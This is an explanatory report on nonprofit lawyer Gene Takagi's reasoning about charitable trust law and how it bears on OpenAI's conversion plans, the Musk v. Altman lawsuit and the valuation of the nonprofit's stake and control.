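# Gene Takagi on OpenAI's planned conversion to a for-profit public benefit corporation

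## Who is Gene Takagi, and what did OpenAI plan to change?

Gene Takagi is a lawyer who advises charities and other nonprofits in the United States. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a charity, which set up a for-profit company four years later to raise money for the work. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn that company into a public benefit corporation, a kind of for-profit business with a stated public purpose, and to take it out of the charity's control. OpenAI dropped the plan to end the charity's control in May 2025 and converted the company that October. Takagi had already addressed the underlying legal question in November 2023, when a fight over who ran OpenAI was in the news. He considered what a charity has to protect once its assets sit inside a company that private investors partly own.

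Takagi is a principal at NEO (Nonprofit and Exempt Organizations) Law Group and has represented more than 700 nonprofits on corporate, tax and charitable trust matters, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's contributor profile, *Gene Takagi*. Takagi has sat on the magazine's board since 2018, so the profile is probably close to a self-description. The firm also runs the Nonprofit Law Blog, where Takagi is contributing publisher and writes most weeks. Takagi is also the legal contributor to Nonprofit Radio, a podcast for people who work in charities, and still held that role in its new-year episode, Tony Martignetti Nonprofit Radio's *2026 Outlook* (2026).

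### The law that binds a charity

The owners of a business can sell it, move it into a new market or close it, and its profits belong to them. A charity has no owners, and its directors run it for a purpose set out in its founding documents. US tax law exempts it from income tax on that condition. American lawyers call such a charity a "501(c)(3)", after the section of the tax code that grants the exemption.

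OpenAI's articles of incorporation, the document that created the charity, give its purpose as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", rather than serving the private gain of any person. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from critics of the planned conversion, bases its case on that clause. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

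Under the principle of charitable trust, a charity may use donors' money, and whatever it built with that money, only for the charitable purpose for which it raised the money. If people give to build a children's hospital, the directors may not build a hotel instead, even if they expect the hotel to earn more. They also may not build the hospital and then give it to a hotel chain. The restriction attaches to the property, whether or not a separate trust deed or trustee exists.

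A charity's directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act for the organisation and its mission rather than for personal gain. Directors of an ordinary company also have a fiduciary duty, but theirs is mostly to serve the shareholders' financial interests. Someone who helps to govern both a charity and a company in which the charity has a stake can therefore have conflicting duties.

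Shareholders can sue directors who they think have cheated them, but a charity has no shareholders, and "all of humanity" is not going to sue. American states therefore make the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, responsible for enforcing a charity's obligations on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general matters for OpenAI because the charity is a Delaware corporation, and California's does because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

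Under these rules, a charity may merge with another charity or shrink, but it can never convert into a business or anything else that is not a charity, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024) explains. If its directors want a business to have its assets, the charity must sell them at fair market value, the price that informed and independent parties would agree on. That gets awkward when the same people are on both sides of the sale.

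### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2024

For its first years, OpenAI was only a charity. Its legal name was OpenAI, Inc., and most writers call it the nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to help pay for developing AI models, which was already expensive (Fortune, 2024). Unlike a charity, the subsidiary could sell shares to investors and give shares to employees as part of their pay.

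The result was a stack of companies. According to Fortune (2024), the nonprofit controlled a for-profit arm, which controlled a holding company, which controlled another for-profit entity. Together these layers made up the operating company, which was a limited liability company (LLC) until October 2025. An LLC is a flexible form whose owners settle most of their rights in a private contract called the operating agreement.

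Two arrangements were supposed to keep the operating company in the service of the mission, and the first was the nonprofit's control. The hosts of Chicago Booth's economics podcast *Capitalisn't* explained that the nonprofit kept the final vote, and that every investor and employee with equity had to accept terms that put the mission first. The legal newspaper Daily Journal listed further safeguards. A majority of the nonprofit's directors had to hold no equity in OpenAI. The board also decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, a technical judgement that also mattered commercially because the commercial agreements with Microsoft, a major investor, covered only technology from before that point.

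The second arrangement was the profit cap. Three professors of nonprofit law and accounting noted in the Omaha Daily Record that investors could earn back up to 100 times what they had put in before the nonprofit took any share of the gains. Everything above the cap went to the nonprofit. At the highest cap, an investor who put in $10 million could take out $1 billion.

For most start-ups, a cap on returns of 100 times the investment would never matter. It would limit OpenAI's investors only if the company became one of the most valuable in history, but that was a real possibility for a company trying to build AGI, and the nonprofit's claim would then have been worth a great deal. OpenAI also advised investors in their agreements to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", and the operating company could spend all its cash on research and never pay them anything. ProMarket, a publication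 on competition and regulation, cited an estimate that OpenAI still attracted more than $20 billion on these terms.

### The board crisis of November 2023 and Takagi's posts

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, citing a lack of "consistent candor" with the board. Within days Altman was back in the job and OpenAI had a new initial board. *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, published in Scientific American, concluded that the nonprofit was now beholden to capitalism and that its structure had been a fantasy.

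That seems too hasty as a point of law. The board had the legal power to dismiss the head of a company in which investors had put billions, and it kept that power after using it. But the episode showed that a board can hold such a power and still be unable to make its decision last, which is a serious weakness in any plan that relies on control to protect a mission.

Takagi first responded on 22 November 2023, five days after the dismissal, with Part One of *An OpenAI-Inspired Nonprofit Law Story* (Takagi, 2023). The story is an invented case about an anti-vaping charity whose documentary film ends up in a company with profit-minded investors. Part One ends with the charity's board in a difficult position, and Part Two works through the board's duties and options. Apart from the title and one sentence at the start of Part Two, neither part mentions OpenAI, and Takagi did not say that the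 facts were the same.

Takagi discussed OpenAI more directly in a later post that accompanied an appearance on Martignetti's podcast, Nonprofit Law Blog's *Nonprofit Radio*. Takagi mildly complained that most stories about the crisis had left out the nonprofit law that may have shaped OpenAI's structure and some of the board's decisions. Takagi also disclosed having given "some very general background" to Paresh Dave, a reporter at Wired, for an article on how to prevent another such meltdown. The article is poor evidence of Takagi's views because it is unclear how much of it reflects Takagi's thinking.

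In the post's one legal judgement about OpenAI, Takagi suspected that the LLC was what lawyers informally call a nonprofit joint venture, a company in which a charity holds a stake alongside private investors in order to advance its mission. A charity in a joint venture does its charitable work through the company, so it has to care about what the company does, whereas a charity that owns shares merely to earn a return on its savings can sell them whenever the price is right and otherwise ignore the business. Takagi could not be certain that the LLC was a joint venture because its operating agreement was private. The suspicion looks well founded, since according to OpenAI the nonprofit created the subsidiary to scale up its research.

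### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 restructuring

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted more money than it could raise on the old terms. According to press reports that relied on unnamed sources, investors had made $6.6 billion of new funding conditional on OpenAI becoming a for-profit within two years, and OpenAI would have to return the money if it missed the deadline. Altman had told staff in September that a more conventional structure was coming.

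On 6 December 2024, three weeks before OpenAI publicly confirmed any plan to change, California deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin wrote to ask the company what the plan was, what its assets were worth and how it meant to move them out of the nonprofit. He was applying the principle of charitable trust when he reminded OpenAI that its articles had "irrevocably dedicated" those assets to its charitable purpose, as The Markup (2025) reported.

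On 27 December, OpenAI confirmed that it planned to turn the operating company into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would receive some of those shares in exchange for its existing interest, at a value set by independent financial advisers. A PBC is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, a stated public benefit and the interests of others whom the business affects. The plan would have made the nonprofit very rich but ended its oversight of the operating company.

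The plan quickly drew objections. In *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, who study nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that the law lets a charity abandon its purpose only in extraordinary circumstances, which OpenAI did not face. They also insisted that the nonprofit receive fair market value and be independent of the company. The signatories of the Not For Private Gain letter argued in April 2025 that a competitive advantage did not justify removing the nonprofit's control, and that the nonprofit might get nothing in return. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had also asked a federal court to block the change, in a suit accusing OpenAI of breaking an agreement to stay a nonprofit. A jury later found that Musk had sued too late, according to the law firm Dalton and Tomich.

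On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would keep control, though the operating company would still become a PBC. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees of the decision and said it followed talks with civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. His explanation is believable, since those two offices, unlike the open letter's signatories, could have taken OpenAI to court.

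OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and the operating company became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI says the company has the same mission as the Foundation and is under its control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection the same day, more than a year after her review began (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that she and California's attorney general had obtained before then. It describes the result as much better than the original proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission.

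OpenAI's operating company had been a for-profit business since 2019, and the restructuring changed it from one for-profit form to another. The charity remained a charity, as the law requires, so it is inaccurate to say that "OpenAI became a for-profit." The restructuring did change the kind of stake the charity holds and the rules under which it exercises control, and Takagi's reasoning concerns these changes.

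Takagi has said very little directly about the restructuring. The detailed posts of 2023 predate all three stages. In a weekly reading list of 10 May 2025, Takagi linked to a news story about the reversal without comment. The exception is a short editor's note in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Nonprofit Resources of the Week* (2025), the list for 8 November 2025. Takagi wrote there that the Foundation, with an estimated $130 billion, was now among the largest 501(c)(3) organisations ever, and perhaps the largest. Takagi believed, correctly, that it was the same legal entity as OpenAI, Inc. Takagi gave no view in the note on whether the restructuring was lawful or the price fair, and ended by asking what charitable activities so large a foundation would engage in.

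## What does Takagi say binds a charity's assets inside a for-profit company?

Takagi answers this question most fully in the anti-vaping story of November 2023. The story involves small sums, but it covers most of the legal questions that OpenAI's plans later raised. The charity in it ends up in trouble despite its good paperwork.

### The film and its investors

The charity exists to educate people about the dangers of vaping. A donor who recently lost a child to throat cancer gives it $2 million on the condition that the money pays for a film about those dangers. The charity hires a filmmaker and makes a documentary, but it still needs money to market and distribute it. The board sets up a for-profit subsidiary, contributes the documentary, valued at $2 million, and sells shares in the subsidiary to a few wealthy investors for $8 million. The subsidiary is now a joint venture, and the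 charity has supplied a fifth of its capital.

Some of the investors then persuade the filmmaker and the charity's founder to make a different film, a romance between the chief executive of an e-cigarette company and an anti-vaping campaigner. The hero would be likeable and cool, even while vaping. The investors would accept an anti-vaping message in the closing credits. They have also lined up well-known actors and another $10 million, which brings the total to $20 million and cuts the charity's share to 10%. The charity's other directors disagree, and the investors are threatening them.

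The charity has very little of the money but a strong legal position. Takagi gave the company founding documents with four terms, which every investor saw before buying shares:

- The charity's part in the venture must further its charitable purpose.
- The venture must let the charity act only for that purpose, with any benefit to the other investors being incidental.
- The company must not operate mainly to benefit its owners.
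- The charity manages the company and is its highest governing body.

In Part Two, Takagi added that the charity should have made sure nobody could amend these documents without its approval. Otherwise the investors, who own most of the company, might vote the terms away. Takagi also noted that the law does not require all four terms in every joint venture, but did not say which ones it does require.

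### Why the company cannot do what it likes with the film

Because charitable money paid for the film, the company's owners cannot simply agree to switch from a documentary to a romance, as the owners of an ordinary company could. Takagi's central claim is that even after a charity contributes assets to a company, the company may use them only for the purposes for which the charity raised the money, unless it gave fair market value in exchange. Takagi says that did not happen here.

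The exception makes sense because a charity that receives the full price has cash worth as much as the film, and the restriction now applies to that cash. If the company pays less, its investors get some of the charity's property for free.

Takagi traced the donor's gift in the same way. The donor's condition applied first to the $2 million, then to the film the charity spent it on. If the charity sold the film, the condition would apply to the proceeds, and the charity would have to spend them on another documentary about the dangers of vaping. It could not spend them on school visits, even though those would fit its general mission.

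A charity's purpose binds everything it owns, and a donor's condition can be narrower than that purpose. To identify the purpose, Takagi looks mainly at the charity's governing documents, but also at what it has told the public in its tax filings, on its website and in its fundraising appeals.

The charity's directors also owe duties to the company, because the charity manages it. They must protect the assets the charity put in and advance the purposes stated in the company's documents. They can do both as long as the company's purposes match the charity's. But if the company's documents also required its managers to seek the largest possible audience, the romance might be the right choice for the company even though it was wrong for the charity.

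### Three ways out

The board could refuse to change the film and tell the other owners that the company will make the documentary, even if that rules out a commercial film using the same footage. This option follows the restriction most closely, but the investors and the filmmaker might leave. Takagi warned that losing them could harm the charity and its mission even if the documentary came out.

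Alternatively, the charity could sell its stake at fair market value and hand over the management. Takagi suggested a mix of a fixed payment, a share of the film's later earnings, a message in the credits, and rights to some footage for a documentary to follow the commercial release. If the material has become much more valuable, the charity should demand far more than its original $2 million.

The charity could also step down as manager but remain a part-owner. It would then have to either keep the restrictions on the film or receive fair market value for what it contributed. Takagi's sample terms were a separate documentary, the right to edit everything the commercial film conveys about e-cigarettes, and an anti-vaping campaign. The charity might still share in the profits.

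Takagi did not recommend any of the three, but none of them gives the investors unrestricted use of the film unless they pay for it.

### OpenAI's plans compared with the film

Matching OpenAI's plans to the three options is an application of Takagi's reasoning and not Takagi's own view.

The December 2024 plan most resembles stepping down as manager but remaining a part-owner. The nonprofit would have become a shareholder in a PBC that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", as quoted in the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) by OpenAI's critics. Altman had already shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft in February 2022 that was meant partly to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Musk's lawsuit. Private benefit is the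 use of a charity to enrich private people, and a charity can lose its tax exemption because of it.

The December plan promised the nonprofit payment but not the continuing influence included in Takagi's sample terms, which let a film charity keep editing rights over the part of the film that touched its mission. OpenAI's nonprofit would have hired staff for charitable projects in health care, education and science, while the company ran the AI work. If the charitable restriction passes to the proceeds, as Takagi argues, those projects would also have to serve the nonprofit's purpose of making AGI benefit humanity. OpenAI could argue that they would, since its purpose clause allows it to distribute the technology's benefits and support related educational work.

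The May 2025 plan is closer to refusing the investors, at least on control. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers wrote that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. But the board in Takagi's story refuses the investors what they want, whereas the May plan gave OpenAI's investors the ordinary shares they wanted instead of capped returns. In the October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit again kept the manager's role but accepted new financial terms, so none of Takagi's options describes it well.

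The analogy also has more general weaknesses. A documentary about the dangers of vaping is easy to tell from a romance that makes vaping look glamorous, but a departure from OpenAI's mission is much harder to identify because its technology can serve the mission and the investors at once. OpenAI counts free access to ChatGPT as part of its charitable work, but a free version is also a good way to find paying customers. And while the film charity could use the sale money to make a second documentary, it is far from clear that OpenAI's nonprofit could buy a second leading AI laboratory.

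The operating agreement is private, which is another reason for caution. Takagi wrote on the Nonprofit Law Blog that, without access to it, it was hard to say with any certainty how legal compliance had shaped the events of 2023. The mission-first terms that OpenAI's investors accepted are similar to Takagi's terms about purpose and disclosure. But Takagi could not check whether the nonprofit had a veto over amendments, and without a veto the other terms would be much weaker.

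### Does the restriction bind OpenAI?

OpenAI's founding documents support Takagi's general rule. They include the "irrevocably dedicated" clause that the California attorney general's office cited in its December 2024 letter, and the 2015 certificate of incorporation also forbade using any of the nonprofit's property to benefit a private person. The office requested information from OpenAI by 8 January, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. The request is evidence of the rule the office thought applied, but not that it thought OpenAI had broken the rule.

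On 9 April 2025 a coalition of charities, labour leaders and foundations, led by the San Francisco Foundation, asked the attorney general to go further and sue. The petitioners conceded that the nonprofit's transfer of its staff, work and computing resources to the for-profit in 2019 was technically acceptable, but only because the nonprofit's board clearly controlled the new company. They argued that the crisis of November 2023 showed the board could not use that control, because people with a financial interest in OpenAI had forced it to take Altman back. They asked the attorney general to halt the restructuring, account for the full value of the charitable assets, and move them to one or more independent charities.

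OpenAI drew the opposite lesson from the crisis, replying that virtually all employees had supported Altman and that the nonprofit had come out stronger, with five new independent directors within months and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy. Takagi's story doesn't fully match either account. A charity that defies its partners may lose the people it depends on, and Takagi treated this as a risk of refusing rather than as evidence that the joint venture was improper. By that reasoning, the crisis would not make the 2019 transfer unlawful.

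The petitioners also objected to a change in the nonprofit's purpose. In its 2015 certificate, the nonprofit promised that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning that it would publish the technology for anyone to use. OpenAI replaced this wording in 2020 with the present clause about AGI benefiting all of humanity. The petitioners argued that OpenAI could not use earlier donations, or anything it had developed with them, for the new purpose. Takagi reasons the same way when he traces the gift to the film. The argument seems weaker here, because "seek to" and "when applicable" gave the board a lot of discretion from the start.

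In its reply of 15 May 2025, OpenAI denied that it had breached a "purported charitable trust", but its main argument applies even if there was one. OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit's charitable assets are now mainly its stakes in the operating company, and that nobody has diverted those stakes to private purposes. In exchange for the assets it transferred in 2019, the nonprofit received a capped stake in the company, in addition to its claim on profits above the cap. The nonprofit's board had obtained an independent valuation, and OpenAI said the capped stake represented the assets' fair market value.

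That is Takagi's exception, so the fairness of the exchange matters a great deal. OpenAI gave no figure for the valuation and described what the nonprofit had transferred as "certain assets". In the summary judgment order, the judge recorded as undisputed that OpenAI moved "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit, and all its employees. The nonprofit also had a claim on the remaining profits, but it would receive nothing from that claim until returns had passed a cap of more than $250 billion.

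The exception is also hard to apply because Takagi wrote that the company had not provided fair market value for the film, but did not explain why, even though the film charity owned part of the company. The film may have been worth more than $2 million, as Takagi suggested when discussing a sale. Or Takagi may think that a charity that puts an asset into its own joint venture has not sold it at all. In that case, OpenAI's technology would have remained restricted no matter how good the valuation was.

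If OpenAI is right about the exchange, the operating company owns the technology free of any charitable restriction. Only the nonprofit's control and the company's own documents would then tie the technology to the mission, which makes the December plan to give up control look worse.

OpenAI also rejected the petitioners' comparison with the 1990s, when California regulators required nonprofit health providers that became businesses to fund independent foundations. It said that its nonprofit was not converting, and that those actions relied on a statute about health facilities. It said Mozilla was a better comparison, because the Mozilla Foundation controls the for-profit company that makes the Firefox browser. OpenAI's point about conversion was correct by May 2025, but the petitioners wrote in April, when the plan was still to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general negotiated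 changes with OpenAI instead of taking it to court, so no judge ruled on the petition.

### Musk v. Altman

A federal judge considered charitable trust in a lawsuit in which Musk argued as a donor. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He claimed to have attached two terms to the money, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

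The donor in Takagi's story stated the condition when making the gift, whereas Musk had to establish his partly from old emails. In September 2017 he told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" That November another co-founder, Greg Brockman, wrote in his private notes, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". These exchanges are embarrassing for OpenAI, but they are weaker evidence about the terms of Musk's earlier gifts, because he had been giving $5 million a quarter since 2016.

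Takagi imagined that the film's donor would be horrified by the romance. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had a similar thought in 2018 when Altman described plans for a commercial venture: "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?"

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block the conversion before trial. She wrote that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm", Local News Matters reported.

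In January 2026 the judge sent the claim to trial. Under the California case law she applied, a charitable trust requires property, a charitable purpose, and a giver who shows an intention to create the trust. OpenAI argued that Musk had named no specific purpose and that a donor has no right to sue, especially one who had given through intermediary funds that took ownership of the money. The judge held that a donor can enforce a charitable trust alongside the attorney general. She cited a case in which a donor had sued a foundation at the University of California, Los Angeles over the terms of a gift for a professorship in heart and chest surgery. Takagi's story doesn't cover who could sue the charity, but on the judge's reading of California law, the film's donor probably could.

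The trial began on 27 April 2026. Musk had dropped his fraud claims, leaving claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at another's expense). His lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had donated without conditions, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

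The nine jurors decided neither point because they found on 18 May, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The time limit for breach of charitable trust was three years, FindLaw reported, and Musk had filed in August 2024. OpenAI argued that this period had begun long before, since Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The jury's finding was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims "as untimely", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

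OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "a substantive one". It was substantive about Musk's delay, but it did not establish whether OpenAI's assets were in charitable trust or whether anyone had misused them. So Musk was wrong to say that it created "a precedent to loot charities", a remark quoted in Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, but he would have to overturn the finding on timing before any court could decide whether a trust existed. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were not parties to the case, so the finding does not bind them.

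## What should the nonprofit be paid for its assets and its control?

Takagi's main point about price is that an asset may be worth much more than a charity spent on it. For example, the documentary might be worth much more to investors who could release it commercially. Takagi wrote that the charity's board is legally responsible for getting fair market value "based on whatever restrictions may or may not apply".

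A buyer who could use the footage only for an anti-vaping documentary would not pay much for it. If the sale lifts the restriction, the buyer can use the footage commercially and should pay a commercial price. If the board charged the documentary price and then let the buyer make the romance, it would be giving the buyer the difference.

Takagi also required fair, arm's-length negotiations and warned that a company with few owners is hard to value. Takagi suggested including a share of the film's later earnings in the price. This would help because the charity would still gain if the valuation turned out to be too low.

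Takagi does not seem to have commented on OpenAI's valuation, so this report, not Takagi, is applying these rules to it. OpenAI clearly could not have settled the matter by refunding the donations. The nonprofit had raised about $130 million by 2019, Rose Chan Loui said on the podcast 80,000 Hours in November 2024. Investors valued the operating company at $157 billion when she spoke, more than a thousand times as much. The investors' money had paid for much of that growth, so the nonprofit was not owed the full $157 billion either.

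### What the nonprofit had to sell

The nonprofit's most valuable possessions were its claim on profits above the caps and its control of the operating company. The claim is hard to value partly because outsiders do not know how much investors could receive in total before reaching the caps. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast, had heard estimates from $200 billion to $1 trillion. Chan Loui thought the total was above $1 trillion, because Microsoft alone had invested more than $10 billion with returns capped at up to 100 times its investment. The judge in Musk's lawsuit recorded only that the total was over $250 billion.

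A simplified example, the author's own, shows how much depends on this number. Suppose the caps total C and the company eventually distributes V to everyone with a claim on it. The old structure gives the nonprofit V − C, or nothing if V is below C. The 26% stake the nonprofit received in October 2025 gives it 0.26V. The old claim is worth more when V − C is greater than 0.26V, which means when V exceeds C ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35C.

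| Total distributed (V) | Old claim if caps total $250bn | Old claim if caps total $1tn | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200bn | $0 | $0 | $52bn |
| $1tn | $750bn | $0 | $260bn |
| $2tn | $1.75tn | $1tn | $520bn |
| $10tn | $9.75tn | $9tn | $2.6tn |

The 26% stake is better than the old claim unless OpenAI becomes one of the most valuable companies ever. Nobody knows whether it will, so a fair price has to weight each possible outcome by its probability. Wiblin gave the example of a company with a 99% chance of making nothing and a 1% chance of making $100 trillion. A claim on nearly all of its profits would be worth about $1 trillion, even though it would probably never pay out, while a 26% stake would be worth $260 billion. Anyone who expects AGI to transform the economy, as OpenAI does, should therefore put a high price on the old claim.

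The example leaves out several things:

- **The warrant.** The nonprofit also received a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The stake's value implied that the company was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, so the warrant pays only if it is worth roughly $5 trillion or more in 2040. This is similar to Takagi's share of later earnings, but it starts at a much higher level than the estimates of the caps.
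- **Dilution.** When the company sells new shares, the nonprofit's percentage falls. Under the old structure, new investors would have brought new caps with them and pushed C up.
- **Timing.** The old claim paid out last. Shares can gain value, and the nonprofit may be able to sell them, long before that.
- **The share below the caps.** The nonprofit also held a capped stake from 2019, which makes the old structure worth more than the table suggests.

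The example also assumes that V would be the same either way, which OpenAI would dispute. Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, argued that the new structure would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required (Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*). If investors had refused to fund a capped company, the nonprofit might have kept a claim on profits that the company never made. But OpenAI had already raised more than $20 billion on capped terms, and Wiblin wondered whether SoftBank or another investor would have accepted them again. Chan Loui also pointed out that investors would hardly have argued about the caps if they never expected to reach them.

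### The figures from 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 Taylor promised that in any restructuring the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake", Fortune (2024) reported. Reports around that time put the planned payment at $37.5 billion in shares, and later accounts gave a range of $30 billion to $40 billion.

This offer was hard to judge from outside. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that even valuation experts could not tell whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. One clue was a tax filing in which OpenAI reported no "controlled entities", a term the tax code defines. Chan Loui took this to mean that the nonprofit had a right to no more than half of future profits. At a valuation of $157 billion, its share would be worth at most $78.5 billion, before any payment for control.

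On 10 February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's stake and said they would return it to its original purpose. Altman quickly tweeted "no thank you", although the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board. In 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, Chan Loui said the board did not have to accept and could consider whether Musk had the money and how a sale would affect the mission. But the board would have to explain why any lower price was fair, so the offer set a kind of floor for the price.

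Musk owned a competing AI company and was suing OpenAI, so his $97.4 billion offer is weak evidence of what a disinterested buyer would have paid. It may also have been too low. SoftBank was then discussing an investment that valued the whole company at $260 billion, and Chan Loui was unsure whether Musk's offer was enough at that valuation.

In September 2025 Taylor announced that the nonprofit's stake "would exceed $100 billion". Under the final terms, given in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, plus the warrant. Microsoft received a 27% stake worth around $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

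Most of the increase from $37.5 billion to $130 billion came from the company's growth rather than bargaining. The first figure was 24% of a company worth $157 billion, and the second was 26% of a company worth about $500 billion. Musk's offer came to 62% of the $157 billion valuation, or 37% of the one SoftBank was discussing. The nonprofit's main gains between the first plan and the last were keeping control and receiving a warrant of uncertain value. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that OpenAI had not said publicly how many shares the warrant would provide.

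A later tax filing shows that at the end of 2025 the nonprofit held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares, presumably the warrant. The total of $167 billion made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

The stake is probably worth a lot more now. In November 2026 OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). A 26% stake would be worth $325 billion at that valuation. The nonprofit's stake is probably worth less than that, because OpenAI also raised $122 billion in March, and new shares reduce the nonprofit's percentage.

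Very little of this is money the nonprofit can spend. It started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million that year, roughly one four-thousandth of its year-end assets. Wiblin warned in 2024 that a payment only in shares could leave the nonprofit unable to fund AI safety work during the years when it mattered most. Chan Loui agreed and hoped for a mix of cash and equity. OpenAI plans to list on the stock market in 2027, which should make the shares easier to sell.

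### Can anyone put a price on control?

Buyers usually pay extra for a stake that lets them control a company. Chan Loui and Wiblin put this control premium at 20% to 40%. An activist interviewed by Marketplace (2025) argued that OpenAI owed the nonprofit a premium of at least 20% of the company's value. At a valuation of $157 billion, that is about $31 billion, so an offer of $37.5 billion would have left only about $6 billion for everything else.

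Lawyers disagreed about whether the law required a separate payment. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at the investment firm Hangar Management, told Transformer it did not. Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz believed the nonprofit had to be compensated for everything of value it lost, including control. According to Chan Loui, the nonprofit's own lawyers agreed that a premium was due, though nobody knew how to calculate it.

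Chan Loui also doubted that any sum would be enough. "It's not a numerical amount", she said on 80,000 Hours. "It's a position that is rare." The nonprofit could direct the work of a company that might build AGI, but a foundation that only made grants would have to influence that work from outside.

Wiblin distinguished what others would pay for control of OpenAI from what the nonprofit would need to pursue its mission equally well without that control. Fair market value measures only the first. Governments and technology companies might bid a fortune, and the nonprofit could still do less for its mission with the money than with control. This seems right, and it makes the December 2024 plan hard to justify by price alone.

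But control of a company that cannot raise money may not be worth much. OpenAI's latest investors could reclaim their $6.6 billion, with 9% interest, if the company missed its restructuring deadline. Chan Loui suspected that the nonprofit had already lost control in practice, and that the best it could hope for might be to "take the money and run".

Because the nonprofit kept control in October 2025, it mainly gave up its claim on profits above the caps. Critics say it gave this up for far too little. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that humanity surrendered "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars" that it was already entitled to. His argument relies partly on Greg Brockman's old assurance that the caps would return "all but a fraction" of the money to the world.

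The table shows that losses of this size are quite possible, and they could be larger if OpenAI distributes several trillion dollars. But the nonprofit was entitled to a share of profits that might never exist, and it received stock that is already valuable. To show whether the nonprofit was underpaid, both critics and OpenAI would need to estimate the odds of a very large payout.

Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the first plan, called it a "flagrant misappropriation", according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. He was more positive about the final deal, but still saw a "poignant loss" in it because the nonprofit no longer had exclusive control over AGI.

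### Who checked the price?

Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, explained in Bloomberg Law that when a charity sells assets to a business, both the price and the bargaining have to be fair. A fair process usually satisfies a court that the price was fair too, but a fair price is less reliable as evidence of a fair process. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the Delaware Supreme Court found that directors had breached their duties because the process was poor, even though shareholders sold their stock at a premium.

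Jones considers a process fair if anyone with an interest in the buyer takes part only as a buyer, and directors without such an interest negotiate for the charity. If they get this wrong, federal tax law can impose substantial penalties on them. Jones was fairly optimistic about OpenAI because most of its directors would have no financial interest in the buyer and the board had hired valuation experts. But he was writing in November 2024, before OpenAI had published a plan.

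Chan Loui was more worried about the people doing the bargaining. The employees held equity in the operating company, so any money they could keep from the nonprofit might go to them. The nonprofit's directors were part-time, and many observers thought they were friendly to Altman. She wanted the nonprofit to have its own valuation experts and lawyers.

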